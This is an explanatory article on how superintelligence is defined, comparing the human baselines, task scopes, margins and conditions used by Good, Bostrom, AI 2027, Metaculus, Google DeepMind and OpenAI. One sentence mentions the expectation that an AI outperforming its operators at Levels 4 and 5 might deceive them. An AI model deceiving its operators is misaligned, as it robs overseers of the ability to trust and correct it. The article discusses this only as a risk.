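# Which humans superintelligence must beat: the baselines used by AI companies and forecasters, 2023 to 2026

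## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 under another name, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current term with a 2014 book. In 2025 Meta and Microsoft each named a team after it, a practice that Fortune (2025) called "better marketing than science". Most writers place superintelligence one step above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. A definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans the machine must outperform, and people who use the word disagree about this.

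*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines superintelligence as an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry means a system that can "perform better than all humans combined, at all tasks". Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has spoken of an intelligence 10,000 times greater than a human's. These descriptions set different bars. For example, a machine could be better at chemistry than the world's best chemist and still discover less in a year than all chemists combined.

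Anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine is superintelligent needs answers to five questions:

1. Which humans must it beat?
2. At which tasks?
3. Must it win on each task separately, or only overall?
4. By what margin?
5. Under what conditions? That covers the tools and time each side gets, and how many copies of the AI may work at once.

### Which humans

The answer to the first question is the human baseline, the person or group whose performance the AI must exceed. Small differences in wording can change the baseline a lot. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", as quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes on the subject. A program that beats 99 of every 100 chess players meets that standard at chess, but if the baseline is the best human, it must beat the best player too.

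A definition of superintelligence as "smarter than all humans" also has to specify whether that means smarter than each person individually or smarter than everyone working together. Suppose one contestant in a pub quiz knows 70 of the 100 answers and nobody else knows more than 50. She beats each of the others individually, but if they pool their answers, they may well know 95 and beat her.

Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the same distinction in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He argues that a single AI with every human ability would on average outperform any person, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already used the collective baseline, describing systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

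How capable a pooled group of people is depends on how well its members cooperate. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one, and a large enough group may get in one another's way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), idealises the group by counting the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Real committees do worse, so a definition that mentions humanity "combined" without saying how well it is organised could mean either the ideal group or a realistic one.

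Defining superintelligence as more than human level works only if there is such a level, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives two reasons to doubt it in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. First, people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, so an average adult, a competent professional and a world champion set three very different standards on each task. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine that matched people on one would be far ahead on some others and behind on the rest. People are uneven too, and the best chess player alive would probably not stand out as an oncologist. "The best human at every task" therefore describes a group of champions, a different one for each task, rather than any one person. Deni Ellis Béchard adds, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*,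 that AI looks uneven, and people don't, only because people have made themselves the standard.

### Tasks, scoring and margin

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) objects that this treats all other work as worth less. It also notes that writers disagree about whether to include physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed a test of AGI in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. Suleyman's "all tasks", read literally, includes physical tasks like this one, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

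Taken literally, though, "all" is a standard no possible machine could meet. Competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no AI can outperform a competent human at the game. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky avoids this problem by accepting performance that is either well above all humans or impossible to improve on. The more common solution is to write "virtually all", but that doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) plots a superintelligence that leads a human in 17 domains out of 20. It would matter a good deal whether the other three included scientific research or only minor skills such as wine tasting.

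A definition also has to specify how the comparison is scored. In a task-by-task comparison, the AI must beat the best human at each task. In an overall comparison, scores are added or averaged first, so strength on some tasks can offset weakness on others. Suppose the best human at each of ten tasks scores 80 out of 100, and an AI scores 95 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth. The AI wins the overall comparison with an average of 89.5 but fails the task-by-task comparison because of the tenth task. Averaging also makes the human baseline unclear. The ten champions average 80, but no single person does, and the best all-rounder might average 60, just as a decathlon winner would lose to specialists in nearly every event.

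The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score is the sum over every task *μ* of 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*μ*), where V(*μ*) is the reward the agent can expect on that task and K(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Yampolskiy argued from this kind of averaging that a computer might already beat any individual human across all possible problems, because one person can master only a small subset of domains. He called the result "somewhat controversial", and few people in 2020 would have said that superintelligence had arrived. The same machine can therefore count as superintelligent under one scoring rule and not under another.

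The margin is how far above the baseline the AI must be, and most definitions specify it only with an adverb such as "far", "greatly" or "much". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the philosopher David Chalmers's attempt at a more precise margin, in which superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This is very demanding, but nobody knows how to measure the gap between a human and a mouse. Chess ratings measure how much better one player is than another, but a definition that covers every domain also needs a margin for skills such as tact and historical judgement, which have no rating system.

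### Conditions

A definition of superintelligence has to say which tools the humans may use. A contestant who would beat each person at a pub quiz table may lose to any of them if they can use their phones. If the definition allows whatever tools people have at the time, the baseline rises as their technology improves, AI included. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the limit, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They avoid this problem by fixing the humans' technology at its 2010 state and their working time at ten years.

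A definition also has to specify how long the AI may take and how many copies of it may work together. An AI that writes a better legal brief than any lawyer, but needs a decade to do it, has not outperformed lawyers in a way that matters to a client. A company can also run many copies of the same model, called instances, at once. If a million instances that share what they learn outperform the best human at some task, one has to decide whether to count them as a single model or as a crowd. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, which is one reason they compare it with large groups of people.

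### Good and Bostrom

Much of the current vocabulary comes from two sentences. One is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is fairly definite on the first three questions: the baseline is each individual person, including the cleverest; the tasks are all intellectual ones; and the machine must win at each. It gives the margin only as "far" and does not specify tools, time or copies.

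This omission weakens Good's own argument. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. But designing advanced machines takes teams supported by whole industries. An AI that surpassed every individual engineer might still be less capable than the organisation that built it, unless it ran fast enough or in enough copies to make up the difference. Good's conclusion may well hold, but it needs these conditions on speed or number of copies, which his definition leaves out.

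In 2014, Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This leaves more open than Good's definition. "Humans" could mean typical adults, the best ones, or all of them together. "Virtually all" allows an unspecified number of exceptions, "of interest" leaves out to whom, and "greatly" is no more exact than Good's "far". Like Good's, the definition specifies no conditions. Bostrom's other wordings are more specific about the baseline. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala record that in 1997 he required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and Wilks (2019) quotes a version about "the best current human minds", which Bostrom concedes is vague.

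Bostrom also discusses humanity's combined intellectual capability, though not in the definition. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises how he thinks machine intelligence might grow. A system first passes human level, then matches the capability of all human civilisation, and later reaches what he calls strong superintelligence. He defines human level as the capability of a representative adult with the information and technology then available in developed countries. Bostrom can therefore be cited for a baseline of a typical person, the best minds or the whole species.

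The baseline sometimes changes when writers borrow a definition. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases Bostrom's superintelligence as an intellect superior "to humanity" in "all" relevant domains, but Bostrom wrote "humans" and "virtually all". It then gives its own definition, with the best human brains as the baseline.

### Where AGI ends and superintelligence begins

Nearly everyone ranks superintelligence above AGI, but they disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that. Genewein and colleagues leave a wide gap between the two. Aguirre sets the bar for AGI itself so high that, by his own account, no human has that type of intelligence.

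| | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | As capable as an individual human at most cognitive tasks | Potentially wiser than all of humanity combined |
| Suleyman's essay | Matches human performance at all tasks | Goes far beyond that |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks |
| Keep the Future Human | At or above top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks | Outperforms collective human expertise across all domains |

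Two people can agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they define the term differently. For example, a machine might be much better than the top expert in every field but unable to outdo a whole field of experts. Aguirre would call it AGI, but by Kokotajlo and Lifland's wording it is already a superintelligence. For Genewein and colleagues, it falls between their two terms. They consider even a system that only equals human experts in every field to be arguably a form of superintelligence, though one below their own bar.

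### Definitions, forecasts and figures of speech

Some public statements about superintelligence define it and others predict when it will arrive, and a speaker may switch between the two within a paragraph. A definition gives the conditions under which the word applies. It can be vague or badly chosen, but events can't refute it as they can a dated forecast. Good, for example, defined his machine and also judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that scores such predictions, lists his as incorrect. That failure doesn't count against his definition, which people still use.

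A figure of speech helps readers imagine something, but it is not a test. The best-known example, Amodei's "country of geniuses", does not by itself specify how many geniuses there are, what fields they work in, or how long they have to work. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the abilities he had in mind, and anyone who wants to test a machine against the phrase needs that list.

A forecast date for superintelligence means little without the definition it applies to. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a definition and two dates in one row of a table. Their median forecast is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100, assuming that AI can do the best human coder's job by March 2027. The other date, December 2027, is when superintelligence arrives in their story, and is not a forecast. Definitions can also change between publications. The AI Futures Project's *AI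 Futures Model* (2025), published that December by the group behind the scenario, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group had previously estimated. It also defines superintelligence over "virtually all" cognitive tasks, where the April 2025 text had "every", so the old and new arrival dates rest on slightly different definitions.

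## Better than the best human at every task

Written forecasts of superintelligence usually take the best human at each task as their baseline. *AI 2027* does this, as do the model that replaced its forecasts and a long-running question on Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events. Their standards differ considerably in how far AI must outperform the best humans and on how many tasks it may fall short.

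### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* tells the story of a company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this process into four milestones, each with a short and a full definition.

The earliest is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best human coder's job on the tasks involved in AI research, but faster and more cheaply. In the full definition, the baseline is the top coder at the company that runs the AI. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human researchers, and on average each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the top coder. Coding here means carrying out experiments. A superhuman coder may be mediocre at deciding which experiments are worth running, a separate skill that Kokotajlo and Lifland call research taste.

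A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job as well as the best human AI researcher, with the same requirements on speed and copies. It does not have to be more skilled. A company with 100 researchers would have 3,000 AIs as good as the best human, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI software would improve about 25 times as fast as with humans alone, rather than 900 times (30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast), largely because the experiments would still have to share the same computers.

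The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher adds a second human baseline, the company's median researcher. The AI must surpass the company's top researcher by twice as much as that researcher surpasses the median one. Artificial superintelligence must meet the same requirement at every cognitive task, measured against all the professionals in each field rather than the company's staff.

| Milestone | Human baseline | Margin of skill |
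|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Top coder at the company | None, but 30 times the speed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Best human AI researcher | None, but 30 times the speed |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Top researcher at the company | Twice the gap between the median and top researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence | Best professional in each field | Twice the gap between the median and best professionals |

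The definitions are not perfectly consistent. A superintelligence is "much better" than the best human in one table and "vastly better" in another. The full definition begins by describing it as roughly a superhuman AI researcher "for every cognitive task", and its next sentence requires a large margin over the best human. But a superhuman AI researcher needs no such margin, so Kokotajlo and Lifland presumably meant the superintelligent AI researcher.

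Forecast dates depend on which of these milestones the forecaster means. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), the host asked Lifland why the scenario put superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland asked which milestone the host meant, then recalled that when the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for something like AGI and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence.

### Twice the gap

The factor of two appears in the full definition of April 2025 and in the definition that the AI Futures Project published that December. The later version requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". A formula in a footnote shows that "2x greater" means twice as great, although the phrase could strictly mean three times as great.

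If the median professional scores 100 at a task and the best human scores 160, a superintelligence must score at least 280, which is the best human's score plus twice the 60-point gap. An AI that scored 170 would beat every human but still fall far short.

This calculation makes sense only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale and the scale continues well above the best human. Many familiar scores meet neither condition. If the median proofreader catches 90% of errors and the best catches 99%, the calculation sets the bar at 117%, which is impossible. Counting missed errors gives a more sensible bar. The best proofreader misses a tenth as many errors as the median one, so an AI two such steps beyond the best would miss one error in 10,000. The same human performance can therefore produce an impossible bar or a merely difficult one, depending on whether the score counts errors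 caught or errors missed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap between the median professional and the best human as a ratio. If the median professional scores 100 and the best human scores 160, the ratio is 1.6, and a superintelligence must score 160 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 410. For AI research, they took the ratio from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. For research taste alone, the figure was 3.25. Since 3.25 × 3.25 is about ten, they estimated that a superintelligent AI researcher would speed up progress ten times as much as a superhuman one. Eight answers from friends are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that their forecast relies heavily on intuition. For most professions,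 nobody has done even a survey this small.

The December 2025 version measures the gap in standard deviations, a unit of how widely a group is spread around its average. An AI's position on this scale depends on what share of people it would beat in an imagined, endless supply drawn from whatever process produced the real profession, for instance by sampling parallel Earths. Its score is how far above the median that share lies on a bell curve. Someone who beats all but one person in about 30,000 is four standard deviations above the median. If the best human is at that level, a superintelligence must be at twelve, which the bell curve gives to roughly one person in 6 × 10^32, while only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

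This method needs no scoring system, only a judgement about who would beat whom, so it can cover work such as diplomacy that nobody scores. But no real people exist at the level in question, so nobody can check whether an AI outperforms all but one in 6 × 10^32 imaginary diplomats. A forecaster has to extrapolate from the differences between real diplomats.

The bar would also be higher in professions with more people, because the best of a thousand people is typically a little over three standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million is nearly five. To address this problem, the AI Futures Project replaces the real median professional with a hypothetical one, the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, if all of them had trained for the job. In a selective field such as theoretical physics, this person would probably be worse than the real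 median physicist. If the median in the earlier example fell from 100 to 70, the gap would grow to 90 and the bar would rise from 280 to 340.

The December 2025 model also defines a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but need not exceed them by the margin required for superintelligence. An AI that narrowly beat the best human at every task would reach this milestone but would not be a superintelligence under this model, although other definitions with the same baseline would count it as one.

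### Metaculus

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question by Metaculus user casens (2021), asked forecasters to estimate the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. For this question, a superintelligent AI is one that can do any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that domain.

The 2021 baseline consists of people who did not have ChatGPT, and later improvements in human performance do not raise it. *AI 2027* gives no such date for its best human.

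The range of tasks is much wider than in *AI 2027*. The examples include playing in the top ranks of physical sports, preparing and serving food, giving psychotherapy, and making discoveries that could have won a Nobel Prize in 2021. An AI without a body can still qualify, because the question lets it design other systems to do the work. It may, for example, build one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery, and neither has to do both. The AI also has up to seven days to learn or invent any ability it lacks, with internet access and the computing resources normal for AIs of its time.

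"Widespread media and historical consensus" settles the question, without a panel of judges or a set examination. This is a weak point because the definition is strict but journalists use the word "superintelligence" loosely. A consensus could form around a machine that has never cooked a meal or played football.

In about October 2025, 332 forecasters put the gap between weak AGI and superintelligent AI at 32.6 months. An older question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks about a "superintelligent oracle", an AI that answers questions rather than acting in the world. Its estimate has been 21 to 22 months. Forecasters may be allowing the extra ten months or so for AI to beat the best humans at physical tasks such as football and cooking, though the two questions also attracted different groups of people.

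### Levels of AGI

A group at Google DeepMind put superintelligence at the top of a scale that it called Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank an AI by the share of people it can match or beat:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
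| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. To judge an AI's written English, for example, one would compare it with that of adults who are literate and fluent in the language. Each level has a narrow form, for systems that do one kind of task, and a general form. Superintelligence is the general form of Level 5. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its competitors at Level 1 in September 2023.

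Level 5 requires an AI to outperform 100% of humans but sets no minimum margin, so being slightly better than the best human is enough. The 100% refers to people, not tasks. A general system earns its level by its performance on most cognitive tasks, so an AI could outperform everyone alive at most kinds of thinking, lose to thousands of people at a few others, and still count as a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. They say the ability to do them makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI.

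Their example of narrow superhuman performance is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can. This comparison holds only if the scientists have just the sequence to work from. Scientists usually establish a protein's shape by experiment, with X-rays or electron microscopes, and one with a laboratory and several months may get a more accurate answer than AlphaFold.

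Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in such tests may use tools, including AI, and suggest deciding task by task. In their example, a fair comparison for a self-driving car would be a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver. OpenAI's April 2026 definition compares AI with the smartest humans, even when those humans use AI.

Morris and colleagues did not provide a set of tests for their levels. Google researchers followed up with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which describes the levels as a first step and proposes a framework of cognitive abilities for measuring AI progress.

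### The Statement on Superintelligence and Meta

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not define the term, but according to an accompanying paragraph, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

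In this wording, "all humans" probably means each human individually, but it could also mean all of them working together. Under the first reading, the ban would apply to a machine slightly better than the best specialists. Under the second, companies could legally build something far more capable than any person. This ambiguity is acceptable in a petition, but legislators would have to resolve it in a law. They would also have to replace "significantly" and "essentially all" with terms a court could apply.

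Meta's public wording in 2025 was even vaguer. In an open letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" and described what it would do for its owner, but he didn't specify which humans it would have to outperform. On a call with investors the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. That definition covers a very wide range of tasks, but "human intelligence" could mean the intelligence of an average adult, a genius or the species.

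### The case for this baseline

The best individual makes a good baseline partly because individuals can take tests. A company can give its top programmer and its AI the same task and compare the results. No one can do this with humanity as a whole, and even a large research team would be expensive to hire. Nearly every kind of work has specialists, and in many fields testers can use rankings or prizes to decide whom to invite. Using an individual also avoids having to estimate how well a group of people would cooperate, which any collective baseline requires.

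If an AI outperforms 99% of translators, a publisher with an important book still has reason to hire one of the remaining 1%. Once it outperforms all of them, quality is no longer a reason to hire a human. The AI Futures Project similarly describes its superhuman AI researcher as a system that makes all human researchers obsolete. Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge around this point, at Levels 4 and 5, where an AI that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks might be able to deceive them.

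Testing against the best human is harder than testing against a typical one. Suppose an AI beats all of 100 programmers chosen at random. By the usual statistical standard, this shows only that no more than about 3% of programmers are better than the AI, so in a profession of a million people, about 30,000 could still be better. To show that the AI beats everyone, the testers have to find the best person and persuade them to take part. Finding that person is easy in chess, where ratings identify the champion, and much harder in management or teaching, where people disagree about who is best. The best person may also improve or be replaced, whereas the median changes slowly. An AI that beats every living mathematician this year could lose to a talented student next year.

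### The composite human

This standard compares a machine with the best human at each task, and different people are best at different tasks. A machine could therefore be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived and still not meet the standard because one person was better at negotiating.

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) explains AGI as a composite of the most capable people who also knows 100 languages, has a prodigious memory and is willing to work for less than the minimum wage. Aguirre sets the minimum for superintelligence higher, at many such AGIs that each far exceed the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

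The composite of the best humans at each task is a less unfair baseline than it looks. A hospital that needs a surgeon and an accountant hires two people, and an AI meant to replace them has to compete with both. Some of the definitions also let the AI be a composite. Metaculus allows it to build a separate specialist for each task, and Kokotajlo and Lifland require a superhuman coder to have expertise varied enough to replace top coders with complementary skills.

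*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises the deeper objection that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities, shaped by evolutionary pressures, and that there is no reason to treat it as the natural reference point for machines. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently an AI learns important new tasks, including ones that no human can do. This may well be a better guide for researchers deciding what to build, but it does not help someone who wants to know when machines will outperform people, because that question requires a comparison with people. The two approaches can also be combined. Metaculus gives the AI seven days to acquire a missing skill, which tests its speed of learning against a human baseline.

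### One weak task

If superintelligence must beat the best human at every task, a single exception is enough to refute a claim that it has arrived. With enough searching, a skeptic could probably find a task, such as writing jokes, at which some human is still better.

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect weaknesses of this kind to last long. They think an AI extremely good at AI research would carry much of its skill over to other fields, especially if its developers trained it for general ability. They roughly estimate that this broadening accounts for 40% of the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and a superintelligence, and the higher margin accounts for the rest. Their median estimate for closing the whole gap is about two months. The 80% interval runs from about four days to more than a century, so they allow that some abilities may be very hard to develop.

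Morris and colleagues instead think a system should have to pass a very high percentage of tests at a given level, but probably not all of them, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent across every task. They argue that although a critic might always find one more test the AI would fail, at some point the remaining failures are too specialised to matter in practice.

Counting an AI's failures treats them all as equally important, but some matter more than others. It is reasonable to overlook a weakness at jokes, but a weakness at noticing its own mistakes would affect nearly everything else the AI did. An AI that could not plan beyond a week would be of limited use as a scientist or a general, however well it did on shorter tasks.

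### How many tasks are "virtually all"?

Under definitions that say "virtually all", an AI can fail at a few tasks and still qualify. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, writing variously of "most" tasks, a "majority" of tests and a "very high percentage". An AI that won 60% of the comparisons would satisfy only the first two. Genewein and colleagues, who compare AI with a company or a whole field of experts, also write "virtually all" without giving a number.

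El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that projections like *AI 2027* rely on "sometimes vague definitions". The short definitions deserve this criticism more than the full ones. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also describe the scenario's central thesis as the claim that AI will become smarter than most humans, a far lower bar than the one Kokotajlo and Lifland set.

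The AI Futures Project defines a top-human-expert-dominating AI as one that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States if it were dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all the jobs at once, since there may not be enough computers, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. A superintelligence must be able to automate the same 95% while exceeding the best human by twice the gap.

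This test is much more definite than "virtually all", and it fixes the human baseline at people's present ability. It also drops jobs that require someone to be present, although surgeons and judges do a great deal of thinking at work. The test doesn't specify which jobs may make up the remaining 5%, so they could be obscure clerical posts or the most important research positions in the country.

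*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) counts tasks instead of jobs. It sorts them into families, such as programming or planning, and compares the AI's average score in each family with that of a team of experts. The margin is

*m* = (AI's average − experts' average) / standard error of the difference,

where the standard error measures how much the difference might vary by chance. The AI wins a family if *m* reaches a chosen threshold, for example 2, and its coverage is the share of families it wins. An AI that won 17 families out of 20 would have a coverage of 0.85. The paper's definition of superintelligence requires the AI to surpass the experts in all of them. The same rule would work with the best individual in place of the team, and a forecaster who preferred "virtually all" could simply set the required coverage at 0.95.

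But unlike the AI Futures Project's margin, *m* measures how confident the testers can be that the AI is ahead, so it can rise with the number of tasks even if the AI doesn't improve. Suppose the AI leads by an average of one point, and the difference between the two sides varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks in the family, the standard error is 1 and *m* is 1, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.5 and *m* rises to 2, so the same AI passes. A long enough test would let a one-point lead count as superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project would require a lead of twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

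## Better than the smartest humans even when they use AI

Most definitions that compare AI with the best individuals leave open whether those individuals may use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of policy proposals dated 6 April 2026, allows it, defining superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". The definition comes from the paper's opening, which Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"* reprints. In the same sentence, OpenAI claims that a transition toward such systems is beginning.

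Several news reports changed the definition. Goldman (2026), in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform "the smartest humans", omitting the clause about assistance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches* set a still lower standard, systems that "can outperform humans". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) gave a common meaning of the word, software that can outperform humans "at all kinds of tasks". Techstrong's *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* set a higher standard, AI that outperforms "the collective brilliance of humanity". The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* kept the clause about assistance but reworded it slightly.

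Fortune's version omits the clause about humans using AI, which can change whether a system meets the standard. Suppose the best lawyer scores 80 on a legal test without AI and 95 with an AI assistant, and a new system scores 88. The system meets the standard for law under Fortune's version but not under OpenAI's.

### Which AI and which humans

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which AI the humans use, and the height of the bar depends heavily on this.

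| The humans' assistant | What the new system must do |
|---|---|
| A fixed older model, such as the best one on sale in April 2026 | Beat people who use that model |
| The best other model available at the time | Beat people who use its closest rival |
| The new system itself | Beat people who can hand it the task |

If the humans use an old AI model, the baseline barely changes, and each new generation of AI is more likely to beat it. If they use the best rival model, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on what other companies sell. A system might outperform every assisted human in March and lose that status in April, without having changed at all, because a competitor releases an equally good model and people start using it.

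People also don't all have access to the same AI. In a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI accepts that some systems may need safety controls, but argues that taking part in the AI economy shouldn't depend on "access to the most powerful models". If a company kept its best system to itself, everyone else would have to compete using a weaker one, and the best system's lead over them would partly reflect the company's rules on access.

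The result also depends on how much computing each side gets. A scientist who can run a thousand copies of last year's model for a month may well beat a single copy of this year's model running for an hour. To compare them fairly, evaluators would need to give both sides the same computing budget, or at least state what each side gets.

"The smartest humans" could mean individuals or groups working together. AI assistance makes this distinction less clear, because one person directing hundreds of AI agents is running something like a small organisation. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing AI with large groups of experts.

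The smartest people are also not always the best at a given task. A brilliant physicist would probably be worse at preparing a tax return than an ordinary tax accountant. When people use AI, the best performer might be someone unusually good at noticing when the AI is wrong, rather than the smartest person or the leading specialist.

AI can also slow experts down. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on code they knew well. Access to early-2025 AI tools made them 19% slower. Requiring these developers to use the tools would therefore lower the bar for superintelligence. OpenAI's word "even" suggests that the system must beat humans with or without AI, so the humans should be free to work without it.

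### The moving baseline

If the humans may use the best AI of their time, the baseline rises as AI improves. Suppose that in 2027 a new system scores 100 on a test of scientific research, while the best scientist scores 60 alone and 105 with the AI assistants then available. In 2028 a better system scores 130, but the best scientist, now using better assistants, scores 135. AI has outscored every unaided scientist since at least 2027 and has gained 30 points, but it is still five points below the baseline.

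Genewein and colleagues point out that education and textbooks, like AI, make people more capable, so any definition relative to human performance has a "moving target" unless it gives a date. They limit the experts in their own baseline to the technology of 2010, which rules out the extreme case where people build a superintelligence and hand it the task.

A later proposal to restrict AI uses a moving baseline. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques increases and "as human capabilities grow". In a post that day, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

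One of those details is whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI. If they do, the limit could fail to restrain models, because a more capable model would make its users more capable, which would raise the limit and permit a still more capable model. If they don't, the limit would rise slowly, only as fast as people improve by other means, such as education.

The proposal also needs a way to measure the gap. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity can show that one model predicts text better than another, but regulators would still need some way to work out from it how far a model is ahead of a person, with or without an AI assistant.

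### When the assistant is the system itself

If the humans can use the system being tested, they can always give it the task and submit its answer unchanged. They will then do as well as the system alone, apart from a small delay. The system can outperform them only if they make its work worse, for example by overruling a correct answer.

Read literally, OpenAI's definition would be nearly impossible to satisfy if the humans could use the system being tested. The smartest humans would presumably learn when to defer to it, and would then at least tie with it. A more sensible test is whether a human adds anything. An AI that diagnoses patients as well alone as with a doctor's help would pass this test, even though it hasn't beaten the pair.

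Chess has gone through something like this. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a good player working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Today's programs are so strong that human advice seldom helps them.

In the November 2026 version of the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues define "human obsolescence" as a system performing virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. For example, if a system scores 97 alone at a task and 97.2 with a thousand experts, the experts are close to obsolete at that task, but they clearly aren't if the combined score is 120.

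This definition solves much of the moving-baseline problem. Both sides have the same AI, so a better model improves both, and nobody has to choose which year's technology the humans may use. It also compares the AI with humans at their most capable, because they can work as a group and use the strongest assistant available.

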